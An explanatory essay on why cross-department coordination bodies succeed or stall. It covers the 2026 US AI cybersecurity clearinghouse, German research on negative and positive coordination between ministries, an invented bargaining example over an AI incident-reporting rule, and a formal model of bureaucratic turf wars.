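# Why cross-department AI coordination bodies succeed or stall inside large institutions

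## What a coordination body is and how to tell whether it works

A coordination body is a committee, council, task force or office that aligns the work of departments that keep their own heads, budgets and powers. Governments, churches and companies create these bodies because some problems involve more than one department. Many of the newest ones deal with artificial intelligence (AI).

A case from 2026 shows why. Anthropic, an AI company, tested how well its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find flaws in software. Working on its own, the model found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on regulation. Several parts of the federal government had reason to be involved. Anthropic consulted the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the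 part of the Department of Homeland Security that protects civilian networks. Then on April 7 the Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve summoned Wall Street's leaders to make sure banks were defending their systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon, knows most about breaking into computers, and the Department of Commerce houses the institute that writes technical standards. None of them can treat such models purely as a danger, because defenders also use AI to find flaws, as the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, explained in *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026).

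On June 2 President Trump divided AI cybersecurity work among several agencies in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Treasury leads an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", where government and industry are to coordinate how they find flaws and release patches. Treasury must consult CISA, the NSA and the National Cyber Director, a White House official. Treasury, the NSA and CISA jointly design a classified test of how well AI models can hack, but the head of the NSA decides which models cross the threshold. The order provided no new money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that Treasury had made no specific budget request for the clearinghouse and that the order left the roles in some of the technical work unclear.

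### Why institutions divide work

Large institutions usually divide into departments because their work requires different kinds of expertise. A bank supervisor and a codebreaker know different things, and each works better under a chief who can judge the work. But the divisions between departments rarely match the problems. Within the US Department of Agriculture alone, one part is responsible for the safety of processed egg products, while others set grades for eggs in the shell and help keep hens free from Salmonella when they hatch, according to GAO's *Who's Watching What You Eat?* (2017).

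Politics adds to the division. More than 99 percent of major US laws from 1947 to 2016 gave some policymaking power to federal agencies, according to *How many major US laws delegate to federal agencies?*. Congress seldom picks only one agency. In *Divided Government and the Fragmentation of American Law*, Farhang and Yaver (2016) found that the average law they studied from 1947 to 2008 delegated power to almost three executive agencies and had about two and a half clauses that gave more than one actor authority over the same regulatory activity. They argue that when one party holds the presidency and the other holds Congress, the two fight over control of the agencies, and Congress spreads power around to keep more of that control. If they are right, much of the overlap is deliberate, and no presidential effort to reduce it will remove the motive. These findings describe US statutes, though,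 and a church or a company divides its work for other reasons.

Division leaves overlaps in some places and gaps in others. Overlaps cost money. *Regulatory Fragmentation* (Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova) found that companies overseen by several regulators have higher costs and slower growth. The damage is worst where the regulators' rules conflict, but rules that repeat each other also take time and money to satisfy. Gaps are harder to see. In 2019 the State Department told Congress it planned to create a bureau for cyberspace security. Officials at six agencies that worked with it on that subject told auditors they had not known of the plan (GAO, *Government Performance Management*, 2023).

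One reason not to merge everyone who deals with a problem is that overlap has its uses. Another is that every merger creates a new boundary somewhere else. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, a 2012 article in the Harvard Law Review, argues that agencies with shared authority compete and keep one another accountable, and that consolidation will not solve the problems that shared authority creates.

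### Five structures

GAO declines to distinguish "collaboration", "coordination" and "integration" because the terms have no agreed definitions, and the Congressional Research Service's *Interagency Collaborative Arrangements and Activities* (2011) found that Congress requires some of these things by law without defining them. It is safer to ask who decides, who pays and who can refuse than to rely on a body's name. The table gives the typical answers for five structures.

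| Structure | Who decides | Who pays | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interdepartmental committee | The members, by agreement | Each member, from its own budget | Any member |
| Lead department | The lead, after consulting the others | Mostly the lead; the others lend staff | The others, on matters within their own legal powers |
| Czar | The czar sets a plan; departments still run their own programmes | The departments; the czar has a small staff | The departments, unless the head of the institution backs the czar |
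| Central office with clearance power | A department proposes; the office approves or blocks | The department | The office |
| Merged department | One head | One budget | No unit, at least formally |

An interdepartmental committee brings together departments of roughly equal standing. Its weakness is that a member who dislikes the committee's direction can stop contributing, which the Congressional Research Service warns can endanger the whole enterprise. Members also tend to check a draft only for harm to their own interests, a habit political scientists call negative coordination.

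A lead department convenes the others and has to produce the result. The Secret Service does this for security at presidential nominating conventions, and Treasury now does it for the AI clearinghouse. A department can be named lead and still lead poorly. According to the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2025), GAO judged that poor leadership by the Department of Health and Human Services hindered the responses to COVID-19 and the 2022 mpox outbreak.

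A czar is a coordinator whom the head of an institution appoints to align departments that the czar does not run. Some American czars have Senate confirmation and legal authority over other agencies' work. The strongest example is the Director of National Intelligence, who helps set the intelligence agencies' budgets and directs how their money is allotted. Others have only their access to the president. One was the first director of the Office of Homeland Security, a post the president created by executive order after the attacks of September 11, 2001. He could still get agencies to act because there was a crisis and everyone knew the president supported him, so it is hard to say how much of his power came from the post itself.

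Clearance power is the power to block a department's decision until a central office approves it. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a branch of the White House budget office, holds this power over important draft regulations. Such an office is powerful, but it usually gets involved late, after a department's staff have written the draft and grown attached to it.

A merged department is the alternative to a coordination body, because the old departments give up their independence. After the Second World War, Congress put the army, navy and air force under what became the Department of Defense. A merger can ease coordination among the departments it combines, but the new department still has to coordinate with others. The Department of Homeland Security absorbed 22 agencies, and by 2010 it needed a written agreement with the Department of Defense on cybersecurity, which gave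 neither department authority over the other.

These distinctions are less clear in practice. On a committee of equals, some members defer to whoever has the most expertise or power, while a lead with full formal authority may find that nobody complies. A body's formal structure is therefore weak evidence of whether it works.

### Three tests

The first test is whether the body produced a joint decision, meaning one that commits more than one department, such as a regulation, a common standard or a shared threshold. Meetings and statements of principle do not count.

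The second test is whether a department then acted differently from how it would have acted alone. This test matters most, but it is much harder to apply because departments are good at presenting their existing plans as joint work.

The third test is whether the body continued after a change of leader, either the head of the institution or the person who ran the body. Many bodies depend on one person's energy. The test is fair only while the problem lasts, since a task force that finishes its task should close.

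A body that passes all three tests succeeds. A body stalls when it tries to make joint decisions but fails, or makes some but declines before they can last. A symbolic body expresses concern but doesn't change its members' decisions. Survival alone is weak evidence of which kind a body is, because a body that asks nothing of its members gives them no reason to oppose it and can go on for years.

One successful example comes from the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014, a job-training law that requires the Departments of Labor, Education, and Health and Human Services to work together. The departments set up three layers, with political appointees from each department giving direction at the top, a committee of career officials keeping the timetable, and nine working groups doing the drafting. GAO credits the working groups with helping to issue regulations and build a common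 system for measuring performance. That passes the first test, and very probably the second, since no department could have imposed a common system on the other two. The evidence on the third is thinner, and consists more of reasons to expect the arrangement to survive than of a record that it has. The duty to work together is in a statute, which outlasted the administration that signed it, and the career officials in the middle layer do not leave with a president.

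The Food Safety Working Group, which President Obama set up in 2009 to coordinate federal efforts, is an example of a body that stalled. GAO credited it with several accomplishments, including better coordination. It stopped meeting in 2011, while Obama was still in office, which was too soon for the third test to apply in its usual form. An earlier body with the same broad purpose had not lasted either. Nearly all the experts GAO interviewed wanted a central body of this kind, so doubts about the idea's usefulness hardly explain why these two ended.

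Symbolism is the hardest of the three to prove, and the best example from the audits fits only approximately. Several federal agencies and interagency groups promote substitutes for the radioactive materials that hospitals and industry use, because a thief could put those materials in a dirty bomb. GAO found in 2021 that the government had set no clear goals for this work and no measures of progress, and that the agencies risked working at cross purposes. GAO does not call the groups symbolic, and their members did support real research. But without an agreed goal, there is no joint decision to point to and no way to show that the groups changed what anyone did. Organisation theorists use the term "decoupling" for the general pattern of a gap between formal structure and daily practice.

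The AI clearinghouse is too new to judge. *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 CISA and Treasury had launched Gold Eagle, a tool that spots duplicate reports of software flaws and helps to validate them. That counts as a pass on the first test. On the second, experts told Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, that the government had oversold the programme, though it could help organisations to decide which flaws to patch first. The clearinghouse has already faced a mild form of the third test. *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in November the White House replaced Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whom Treasury has to consult. Days later, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead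 White House cyber office in interim capacity* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Clayton would fill the post on top of his intelligence and AI duties until the Senate decided on a successor.

### Why good evidence is scarce

There is little evidence about which kinds of coordination bodies work. In 2011, the Congressional Research Service found no systematic, long-term comparison of interagency arrangements. It identified only two studies that covered many policy areas, the first from 1937.

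It is hard to tell whether coordination bodies work partly because of selection effects. Leaders create them for problems that departments have already failed to solve, so simply counting successes and failures would make the bodies look less effective than they are. Voluntary groups bias the count the other way, because departments join most readily when they already agree, and the group then gets credit for that agreement.

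Failures also leave few records. When a committee stops meeting, its members have no reason to publish an explanation and good reasons not to. The end of the food safety group is public knowledge because GAO happened to be auditing the field.

The existing studies focus more on successes than failures. GAO's *Managing for Results* (2014) examined four interagency groups, on homelessness, former prisoners, rental housing and the schooling of military children, chosen because earlier audits had found them following good practice. GAO warned that the findings might not apply to all groups, but the lack of failed groups for comparison is a more serious problem. Even if every group in the study held early meetings to build trust, nobody could tell whether the meetings helped. The 2023 update drew on a wider pool, 58 audit reports from a sample of 224, and included failures. But GAO picked its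 examples to illustrate its recommended practices, showing harm where agencies neglected them and benefit where agencies followed them, so the examples can't be used to estimate how often a body follows all the advice and still fails.

It is hard to compare a new body fairly with the scattered arrangement it replaced, because other conditions change too. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of welfare-to-work programmes, whose results depend on the job market as much as on how well the agencies cooperate. Evaluators also disagree about what success means, and an agency tends to judge its own project more favourably than an outside auditor would.

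The main remaining method is to study single cases closely, looking for a moment when a department changed course and asking why. The State Department's cyber bureau is a small example. The department left the six agencies out of its planning in 2019, but by the time it opened the successor bureau in April 2022, it had consulted senior officials from the relevant agencies. The change followed a recommendation from GAO, an outside auditor that took no part in the coordination.

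## How committees bargain: negative and positive coordination

Unlike its first attempt, the State Department's second attempt at a cyber bureau gave other agencies a say before the bureau opened. Timing is also central to a distinction that two German social scientists, Renate Mayntz and Fritz Scharpf, set out in *Policy-Making in the German Federal Bureaucracy* (1975). They had studied the West German ministries in Bonn as members of a reform group formed in 1969. According to Hustedt and Veit (2014), in *Forschungsperspektiven auf Regierungs- und Verwaltungskoordination*, reformers of the time wanted ministries to anticipate social change instead of patching the law afterwards, which required planning across departments. Mayntz and Scharpf found that departments mostly coordinated in a less ambitious way.

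### Who drafts and who objects

*Negative Koordination in der Klimapolitik* (Hustedt 2014) sets out the steps of the usual practice, known as negative coordination. The lead department drafts a proposal using the information it already has, then sends it to the other departments affected. Each checks the draft for damage to its own area and either objects or lets it pass. Agreement means only that no department rejected the text. None has to think it is the best proposal available or volunteer information that would improve it.

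An objection carries weight because ministers can block the proposal later. According to Scharpf and Mohr's *Efficient Self-Coordination in Policy Networks* (1994), the German cabinet was generally unwilling to act while departments disagreed, so a drafter who overrode an objection would only lose in cabinet. One official told Hustedt that a five-to-three committee vote would be little help because ministers would stop the paper when it reached them. Drafters therefore remove whatever caused the objection or, with experience, leave it out from the start.

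Negative coordination tends towards the lowest common denominator because every objection removes something and no step in the procedure adds anything back. Scharpf called the resulting text *herunterkoordiniert*, roughly "coordinated down". Departments have incentives to guard their jurisdiction, but the officials who do so need not be cynical. Hustedt and Veit trace part of the problem to what the social scientist Herbert Simon called selective perception, the tendency of people in an organisation to notice mainly what touches their own responsibilities. A health official, for example, may sincerely see no use for a clause about banks.

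In positive coordination, the departments concerned draft together from the start and bargain over a joint result. They pool what they know and compare all the options, including those that would need the powers of several departments. If there is a lead department, it acts mainly as a moderator. Agreement is harder to reach because each department has to accept the whole solution, knowing how it will affect its own area. Mayntz and Scharpf treated negative and positive coordination as the ends of a scale, and most real committees fall somewhere between them.

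### Why drafting together costs more

In a committee of n members, negative coordination requires the drafter to check with each of the others, which takes n − 1 conversations. Positive coordination requires every member's gains and losses to be acceptable to every other member, which takes agreement between n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A committee of seven therefore needs 6 checks under negative coordination and 21 pairwise agreements under positive coordination. The German cabinet had 14 ministries when Hustedt studied it, so a committee of them all would need 13 checks or 91 pairwise agreements.

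The number of possible combinations grows even faster. If seven departments each had three options, there would be 3^7, or 2,187, combinations to compare. Nobody compares them all in practice, but Scharpf and Mohr conclude that full positive coordination is feasible only in small groups, though they add that the limit is hard to define precisely.

Negative coordination takes little effort partly because departments drop a proposal as soon as one of them objects. Scharpf and Mohr calculate that if departments' interests are unrelated and proposals are random, a proposal that suits one department has a one in two chance of suiting a second, and a one in four chance of suiting both a second and a third. With n departments, the chance of suiting all of them is one half to the power of n − 1, which is 1 in 64 for seven departments. Real drafters do better because they choose proposals they expect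 to pass and can try again, but each added veto still reduces the range of proposals that can pass.

Departments need to speak openly about what they want and what they could accept to find a better joint solution, but each can get a larger share of the benefits by hiding this information. Negotiation scholars call this the negotiator's dilemma, and more meeting time does not remove it. Positive coordination therefore depends on trust, which departments build slowly and can easily lose.

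### An invented example: the ten-point rule

A hypothetical digital ministry drafts a ten-point rule on reporting AI incidents and sends it to five other departments for review. Each strikes two points that no other department strikes. The numbers in the table are invented and show how much each point would burden the department that objects to it.

| Department | Points it strikes | Cost of each |
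|---|---|---|
| Health | Hospitals must report; reports must describe harm to patients | 2 and 2 |
| Finance | Banks must report; the state pays for a central database | 2 and 2 |
| Transport | Carmakers must report; inspectors may examine vehicle data | 2 and 2 |
| Defence | Military suppliers must report; the public may read every report | 2 and 10 |
| Justice | Employers may not dismiss staff who report; officials may impose fines without a court | 2 and 10 |

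Every department accepted eight of the ten points, and yet nothing is left.

Now suppose that each department gains 1 from every point it did not strike. Health would gain 8 from the full rule and lose 4, for a net gain of 4. Defence would gain 8 and lose 12, so it would refuse, and so would Justice. But if the departments drop two of the ten points, public access and fines without a court, they all benefit. Health, Finance and Transport each gain 6 and lose 4, for a net gain of 2. Defence and Justice each gain 7 and lose 2, for a net gain of 5.

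The departments could not have reached this deal one point at a time. Health will say no to a deal on hospitals alone, because it would lose 2 and gain nothing. It will say yes only if Finance gives way on banks, Transport on cars and so on, and if it trusts them not to go back on the deal once it has conceded. Health also has a reason to bluff, because if it claims that it would lose 10 on the hospital point, the others may drop that point too. If all five departments bluff about everything, they will again agree on nothing.

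A deal is possible in this example because of the numbers chosen. If each objection had reflected a cost of 5, every point would have done more harm to one department than good to the other four combined, and the committee would have been right to strike all ten. A short or empty text therefore doesn't prove that a committee bargained badly.

Scharpf and Mohr tested the same idea with a computer simulation. They gave each player a set of choices and assigned random payoffs to every combination, so that each player's choice affected all the others. In one case, a move would gain one player 77 points, while two others would lose 40 and 18 and the fourth would gain slightly. Under negative coordination, the two losers veto the move. If the first player can compensate them, it gives them 58 points, keeps 19, and the move goes ahead.

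Compensation also raised the average gain, but by less in larger groups. Starting from a random position, four players gained an average of 13 percent of the distance between the worst and best joint outcomes with vetoes alone, and 28 percent with compensation. For eight players the figures were 2 and 7 percent, and for twelve players both were zero. Vetoes did much less harm when the players started from the worst position, because almost any change then benefited everyone. That may be one reason committees often get more done in a crisis.

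The best results came from a mixture in which a small core of players worked out a joint proposal, then checked it with the outsiders and compensated those who would lose. In a group of eight, a core of two or three could reach two thirds to three quarters of the best possible outcome, with far less effort than a negotiation among all eight. The simulation somewhat overstates the benefits of this approach, because it assumes that outsiders report their losses honestly and that arranging compensation takes no effort. Still, it suggests a practical design in which a few departments draft and the rest review. The three departments that carried out the American job-training law of 2014 formed only three pairs that had to agree, which may have made their joint rules easier to write.

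### Three German working groups

Governments often set up working groups hoping that departments will draft together once they meet. In *Inter-Ministerial Working Groups as a Panacea for Coordination Problems?* (2016), Radtke, Hustedt and Klinnert checked whether that happened in three groups in the German federal government. They studied the groups' documents and held 24 interviews in 2014 and 2015, ten on climate adaptation, seven on raw materials and seven on immigration. Most interviewees were section heads or policy officials in the ministries.

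The study examined the group's structure, meaning whether a single ministry led it or at least two shared the lead. It also examined whether members all bargained together or dealt with conflicts one at a time and avoided those they could.

| Group | Who led | How members handled conflict | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate adaptation | Environment ministry | Mostly avoided it | Negative |
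| Raw materials | Economics ministry | Avoided it or settled it in pairs | Negative |
| Immigration | Interior ministry and Foreign Office | Negotiated together in subgroups | Positive |

The climate group dealt with adaptation, which means coping with the effects of climate change rather than cutting emissions. In 2008 the cabinet asked it for an action plan that would set priorities among federal measures. The environment ministry chaired the meetings, proposed the agendas and wrote the first drafts. Hustedt's earlier study of the same group shows how the plan came about. There was no new money, so each ministry had to pay for its measures from its own budget. The environment ministry then sent the others a table and asked them to list projects they were already running or planning. According to one official, everything they sent went into the plan.

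The resulting plan had 134 activities and no priorities. The stated reason was that Germany did not yet have a full analysis of its vulnerability to climate change. Officials told Hustedt that ministries did not want others to set their priorities, though some also blamed a lack of money. She counted the partners listed for each activity and found that 84 percent of activities stayed within one ministry and its agencies, while only 10 percent involved a partner from another ministry's area. Radtke and colleagues go slightly further and say that the plan contained no joint activities at all.

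The theory predicts that a draft will shrink as departments strike things out. This one grew because nobody wanted to strike out anyone else's project. In both cases, each ministry protects its own area and leaves the others' alone. The plan, which the cabinet adopted in 2011, was a joint decision in form, but most of it committed ministries to what they were already doing. It is doubtful that any department acted differently because of it. The group still had some value, since several officials said that it had improved understanding between ministries and made their own ministries take the subject more seriously.

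The raw materials group began in 2007, after world prices for minerals and metals rose steeply and German manufacturers asked the government for help. Two industry associations sat on it alongside the ministries, whose aims openly conflicted. The economics ministry wanted secure supplies for industry, the environment ministry wanted more recycling, and the development ministry worried about conflict and corruption in the countries that exported the materials. The group helped produce a government strategy in 2010, but the economics ministry supplied the drafts and the others did not challenge their content. "We wouldn't make progress working like that", one interviewee explained. When ministries needed to settle a disagreement, they did so in pairs. When prices fell, the ministries felt less pressure to agree, and each went back to insisting on its own aims. That fits the simulation, in which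 vetoes blocked more as conditions improved.

The immigration group started in October 2014 and worked at the higher level of state secretaries, the top civil servants in each ministry. Officials elsewhere had complained that the interior ministry usually dominated the subject and treated it as a security matter. The Foreign Office proposed the group and led it jointly with the interior ministry. The two formed a steering group with the development ministry to merge the work of five subgroups into one report. Interviewees said that everyone in the subgroups could contribute ideas on equal terms. The founding paper was vague and only two pages long, which one interviewee saw as an advantage because ministries had not fixed their positions in advance.

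The study doesn't establish that a shared lead produces positive coordination, mainly because its one positive case had barely begun. The subgroups first met in spring 2015 and had produced no strategy when the researchers interviewed their members. Most of their work had gone into exchanging information and learning one another's vocabulary. All but one of the interviewees were confident that the ministries could overcome their differences, but members of a new committee are usually optimistic. Some also said that certain colleagues were more flexible than others, which Radtke and colleagues suspect may have been a way of assigning blame early in case the group failed.

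The test is also partly circular, because the researchers counted a shared lead as one of the two marks of positive coordination. Any group with a shared lead therefore met half the definition from the start. And since the shared lead, the joint bargaining and the senior membership all occurred in the same group, nobody can tell which of them mattered. The more reliable finding is that two groups created for joint work fell back on the ministries' ordinary habits, which means that setting up a committee is not enough to change how departments bargain.

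### What members think they are there to do

Structure may matter less than what the members are trying to achieve. *Institutional logics in inter-departmental coordination* (Hustedt and Danken, 2017) compares two German interdepartmental committees. Members agreed on a joint result in the committee where a "policy logic" prevailed, but could not agree in the one where a "political logic" dominated. Hustedt and Danken conclude that members' attitudes are crucial to explaining the outcome.

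*Central Government Coordination in Denmark, Germany and Sweden* (Hustedt and Tiessen, 2006) draws a similar contrast between civil servants and politicians. It describes civil servants as experts in a field who look for a solution to the policy problem, and politicians as looking for a solution that works politically, with their party, their coalition partners and the next election in mind. In the ten-point example, a Finance official thinking about policy might trade the clause on banks for a better database, but an official whose minister had promised the banks there would be no new rules couldn't make that trade.

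This is plausible, but the direction of causation is unclear. Officials can work on the policy when the problem is easy, while a bitter dispute brings in ministers and parties. The political logic could then be a symptom of a disagreement that would have made the committee fail anyway. Two cases are too few to separate these explanations.

The German studies also conflict here. In 2014 Hustedt argued that if negative coordination prevailed even in climate adaptation, where there was little conflict, nobody should expect positive coordination on more politicised subjects. Two years later, she and her co-authors classified coordination in the immigration group as fully positive, although immigration was one of the most politicised subjects in Germany. Either the prediction was wrong or that classification was premature. The second is more likely because there was no finished strategy.

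Danken's doctoral thesis, *Coordination of Wicked Problems* (2017), has a better design for part of this question. It compares committees on demographic change in five German states. An ordinary department chaired the committee in Thuringia and Saxony-Anhalt. In Brandenburg, Mecklenburg-Vorpommern and Saxony, the chair was the State Chancellery, the office that serves the head of the state government. If departments bargain badly because the chair has interests of its own to defend, committees chaired by a chancellery should do better, since a chancellery doesn't run schools or hospitals.

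Danken also examined the committees' reports and strategies, separating the parts that described the problem from the parts that set out a programme. This is a useful check because a committee that can't agree on action can still write at length about population figures. He treats Saxony as a case needing its own explanation, although chancelleries also chaired the committees in two other states. That alone is a reason to doubt that moving the chair to the centre of government is enough.

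### How far the German evidence goes

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Germany, which is an unusual place to look for cooperation between ministries. Its *Ressortprinzip*, or departmental principle, makes each minister independently responsible for a ministry. Officials told Hustedt that they relied on it as a right of veto. She argues that the principle, rather than the number of pairs, makes positive coordination so rare in Germany, because officials regard staying out of one another's areas as normal and proper.

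If cost is the obstacle, smaller committees should bargain better. If the obstacle is the independence of ministries, as she argues, a committee of three will behave much like a committee of fourteen, and only changing who holds which powers will help. The German cases don't show which explanation is right, because none of the groups was both small and well established.

Evidence from other countries suggests that the German rule only partly explains negative coordination. Hustedt and Tiessen reviewed the existing research on Denmark, Germany and Sweden and found that negative coordination was the dominant pattern in all three, even though their constitutions and political traditions led them to use different techniques. But all three are fairly similar European parliamentary governments. The pattern may be weaker in the United States, where Congress can order agencies to write a rule together,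 and it may not hold in a church or a company, where one person at the top can often settle a dispute.

Institutions can also ask too much of committees. When departments only need to avoid harming one another, negative coordination may be enough. A transport department that wants to use AI to schedule roadworks must make sure the work doesn't block ambulances, but it doesn't need to write the schedule with the health department. Scharpf (1993), in *Positive und negative Koordination in Verhandlungssystemen*, argues that when departments negotiate within a hierarchy or a lasting network, negative coordination can prevent the damage they would otherwise do to one another. It takes little effort, and in theory it never leaves a member worse off than before.

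Sometimes even less coordination is enough. Scharpf and Mohr cite Philipp Genschel's research on committees that set international telecommunications standards. These committees had heavily overlapping responsibilities, but nobody tried to merge them or set up a joint body above them. Whichever committee was furthest ahead settled its standard, and the others took it into account. The standards fitted together well because everyone preferred compatible standards, even when they would have chosen a different one themselves.

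Joint drafting is worth the effort when the best solution needs powers that no single department has, or when each department's share of the work is useless without the others'. Incident reporting is a good candidate because a department that sees only its own reports may miss a pattern of AI failures across hospitals, banks and cars. Vetoes also cause problems when circumstances change quickly. Scharpf and Mohr point out that even if outside events make the existing arrangement worse, a pure veto system will block any adjustment that one member is better off without. A reporting rule written for an earlier generation of AI models could therefore stay in force because a single department finds it convenient.

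## Turf: why departments refuse to share

A department that blocks a joint rule may believe the rule would do harm. It may also be defending its turf, meaning the tasks, powers and budget it regards as its own. Evidence can sometimes settle an honest disagreement about policy, but it won't persuade a department that already likes the policy and objects to who will carry it out.

One way to tell a turf conflict from a policy conflict is to imagine the same decision with the roles swapped. Suppose a health ministry opposes a plan for the digital ministry to inspect AI tools in hospitals. The conflict is about turf if the health ministry would welcome identical inspections by its own staff, and about policy if it thinks inspections would waste doctors' time whoever ran them. The German ministries in the raw materials group mostly disagreed about policy, and a different chair would not have changed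 their aims.

Real disputes often mix turf and policy motives, and departments nearly always argue them on policy grounds. The health ministry may sincerely believe that its own inspectors would do the job better, and it may be right. For this reason, *Turf Wars* (Herrera, Reuben and Ting, 2016) counts a dispute as a turf war only when an agency keeps a task to itself although sharing it would leave the agencies better off in total. This definition excludes an agency that sensibly turns away a partner with nothing to contribute.

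### What agencies defend

The American political scientist James Q. Wilson thought that government agencies mainly want autonomy, rather than larger budgets, more staff or new powers (Ellison, 1995, *A conceptual framework for analyzing bureaucratic politics and autonomy*). An autonomous agency has undisputed control of its field, with few rivals and few political constraints.

An agency that values autonomy will resist control by politicians and refuse to hand its work to other agencies. It will also turn down new work that would distract it from its main task or expose it to trouble, even when money comes with the work. J. Edgar Hoover, who ran the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) for almost half a century, did not want his agents to investigate drug dealing because they would have had to go undercover among criminals, and he feared corruption and scandal. The Department of Agriculture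 tried for years to give away the food stamp programme, which helps poor people buy food, because it saw farming as its business. Food stamps made up two thirds of its budget, according to a review of Wilson's book *Bureaucracy* by a policy consultant who writes as davekasten.

The FBI's wartime work in Latin America shows an agency guarding a task and trying to get rid of it at the same time. In June 1940 President Roosevelt gave the FBI responsibility for foreign intelligence throughout the Western Hemisphere. Hoover fought the head of army intelligence over the scope of the job so bitterly that the Secretary of War and the Attorney General met to discuss it. But he also tried three times between 1941 and 1942 to give the work up, as Webb found in the service's administrative files for *The FBI and Foreign Intelligence*. He offered it to the navy, then to William Donovan's new intelligence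 office, and then offered to leave Latin America altogether when the army started running its own agents there. Historians have usually described this period as a power grab by the FBI.

Webb concludes that Hoover wanted either all the authority for a task or none of it. Hoover told the Attorney General that if two agencies shared the work and something went wrong, each would blame the other. Duplication was also a problem. In Guatemala, the army tried to recruit a man who was already an FBI agent, failed, and recruited his brother instead.

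Hoover's internal notes are better evidence of his reluctance than his letters, which could have been a pose, since an official who claims not to want power looks more trustworthy. When a deputy reported that a naval officer would recommend taking over the work in Mexico, Hoover wrote on the memo to try to get that in writing. His reluctance faded after the summer of 1942, once the service was doing well. Agencies may dislike new tasks mainly because they expect to fail at them.

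The same files show this attitude stalling a coordination body. In 1939 Roosevelt told the heads of the FBI, army intelligence and naval intelligence to coordinate their work as a committee. They were so wary of losing influence to one another that they stopped attending, and came back only when the war in Europe worsened in the spring of 1940.

One weakness of Wilson's theory is that autonomy can explain almost anything after the fact. An agency that accepts a new task can be described as extending its field, and one that refuses as protecting its core work. The theory makes a prediction only if someone has first established what the agency's staff think their job is. Wilson might not have minded this objection, since he doubted that a true organisation theory would ever exist.

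Still, the theory is useful to anyone assigning responsibility for AI. A department may agree to join an AI committee and then do as little as possible, because the work isn't what its staff joined to do. Davekasten cites the Social Security Administration, whose staff were proud of getting pension cheques out on time and hated having to decide who was truly disabled. He thinks existing agencies might also resist new jobs such as handling possible threats from superintelligent programs. He suggests that it may be better to create agencies that want such jobs, but admits he doesn't know how to get Congress to do it.

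### A model of a turf war

Herrera and colleagues modeled the opposite case, in which the agency wants the task. They believed theirs was the first formal model of how turf wars arise. It has two agents, which could be agencies or people. The first agent controls a task and can keep it, refer it to its partner, or share it.

Whoever has the task then decides whether to work on it. Working reduces that agent's payoff by k and produces an output equal to the agent's productivity, θ, which lies between 0 and 1. An agent that doesn't work produces nothing.

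The agents care about two things. Both value total output, with a weight of m, because they want the problem solved. They also compete for a prize worth β times total output, which could be a promotion, a larger budget or public credit. An agent that works alone gets the prize for certain. If the agents share, only one can win, and the chance of winning depends on how much each produces. With outputs of x₁ and x₂, the first agent's chance of winning is

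(x₁ − x₂ + 1) / 2

Agents that produce the same amount therefore each have a chance of one half. If both work, the first agent's payoffs are:

- Share: m(x₁ + x₂) + β(x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 − k
- Keep: (m + β)x₁ − k

If it refers the task and the partner works, the first agent gets only mx₂.

Both agents in this model want more output and would choose the same policy, so any refusal to share comes from the competition for the prize.

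An agent works only if it is productive enough to make the effort worthwhile. With sole control of the task, its productivity must be at least

θL = k / (m + β)

When the task is shared, the minimum is

θH = [−(m + β/2) + √((m + β/2)² + 2βk)] / β

The minimum for shared work is always the higher of the two, because an agent that shares bears the full burden of its own effort and may still lose the prize. Both minimums fall as the prize grows, so a bigger prize makes agents more willing to work, but it also gives the first agent more to lose by sharing.

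### The model with numbers

Suppose m is 1 and k is 0.5. The first agent's productivity is 0.6 and the partner's is 0.2. The table shows what happens as the prize becomes more important.

| Prize weight β | Minimum to work alone (θL) | Minimum to work when sharing (θH) | First agent's payoff from keeping | First agent's payoff from sharing | Choice | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.58 | Keep | 0.6 |
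| 4 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.50 | 2.54 | Share | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 6.10 | 5.90 | Keep | 0.6 |

At a prize weight of 1, the partner's productivity of 0.2 is below both minimums, so it would not work even if it had the task to itself. The first agent gains nothing by sharing and keeps the task. At a weight of 4, the partner would work, so sharing raises output to 0.8 and leaves the first agent very slightly better off. At a weight of 10, the partner would still work, but the first agent keeps the task and output falls back to 0.6. Referring the task is never attractive, since it would earn the first agent at most 0.2.

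The reversal happens because sharing affects the first agent's payoff in two ways. The partner adds 0.2 to output, which is worth 0.2 to the first agent when m is 1. Sharing also changes the first agent's expected prize. If it keeps the task, it gets a prize of 0.6β for certain. If it shares, the prize grows to 0.8β, but its chance of winning is only 0.7, so on average it gets 0.56β. Sharing therefore adds 0.2 to its payoff from output but lowers its expected prize by 0.04β. These amounts are equal when β is 5, and above that the first agent keeps the task. The partner starts working on a shared task when β reaches 2.5, so collaboration happens only when β is between 2.5 and 5.

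When the prize weight is 10, keeping the task is a turf war in the strict sense. The first agent gains 0.2 by shutting the partner out, while the partner loses 2.1, getting 0.6 instead of the 2.7 it would have had from sharing. Both would be better off if the first agent shared the task in return for a side payment of 0.3 from the partner. The model excludes such payments because agencies can rarely buy a share of one another's work. In Scharpf and Mohr's simulation, such payments saved good proposals from vetoes.

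A more capable first agent can also make the result worse. At the same prize weight of 10, a first agent with a productivity of 0.25 would share the task, and the pair would produce 0.45. At a productivity of 0.3, it keeps the task, and output falls to 0.3. At 0.8, it shares again, and output rises to 1. A weak agent shares because it cannot achieve much alone, and a very strong one shares because it will probably win the prize anyway. An agent in between keeps the task because it can manage alone and fears losing the credit.

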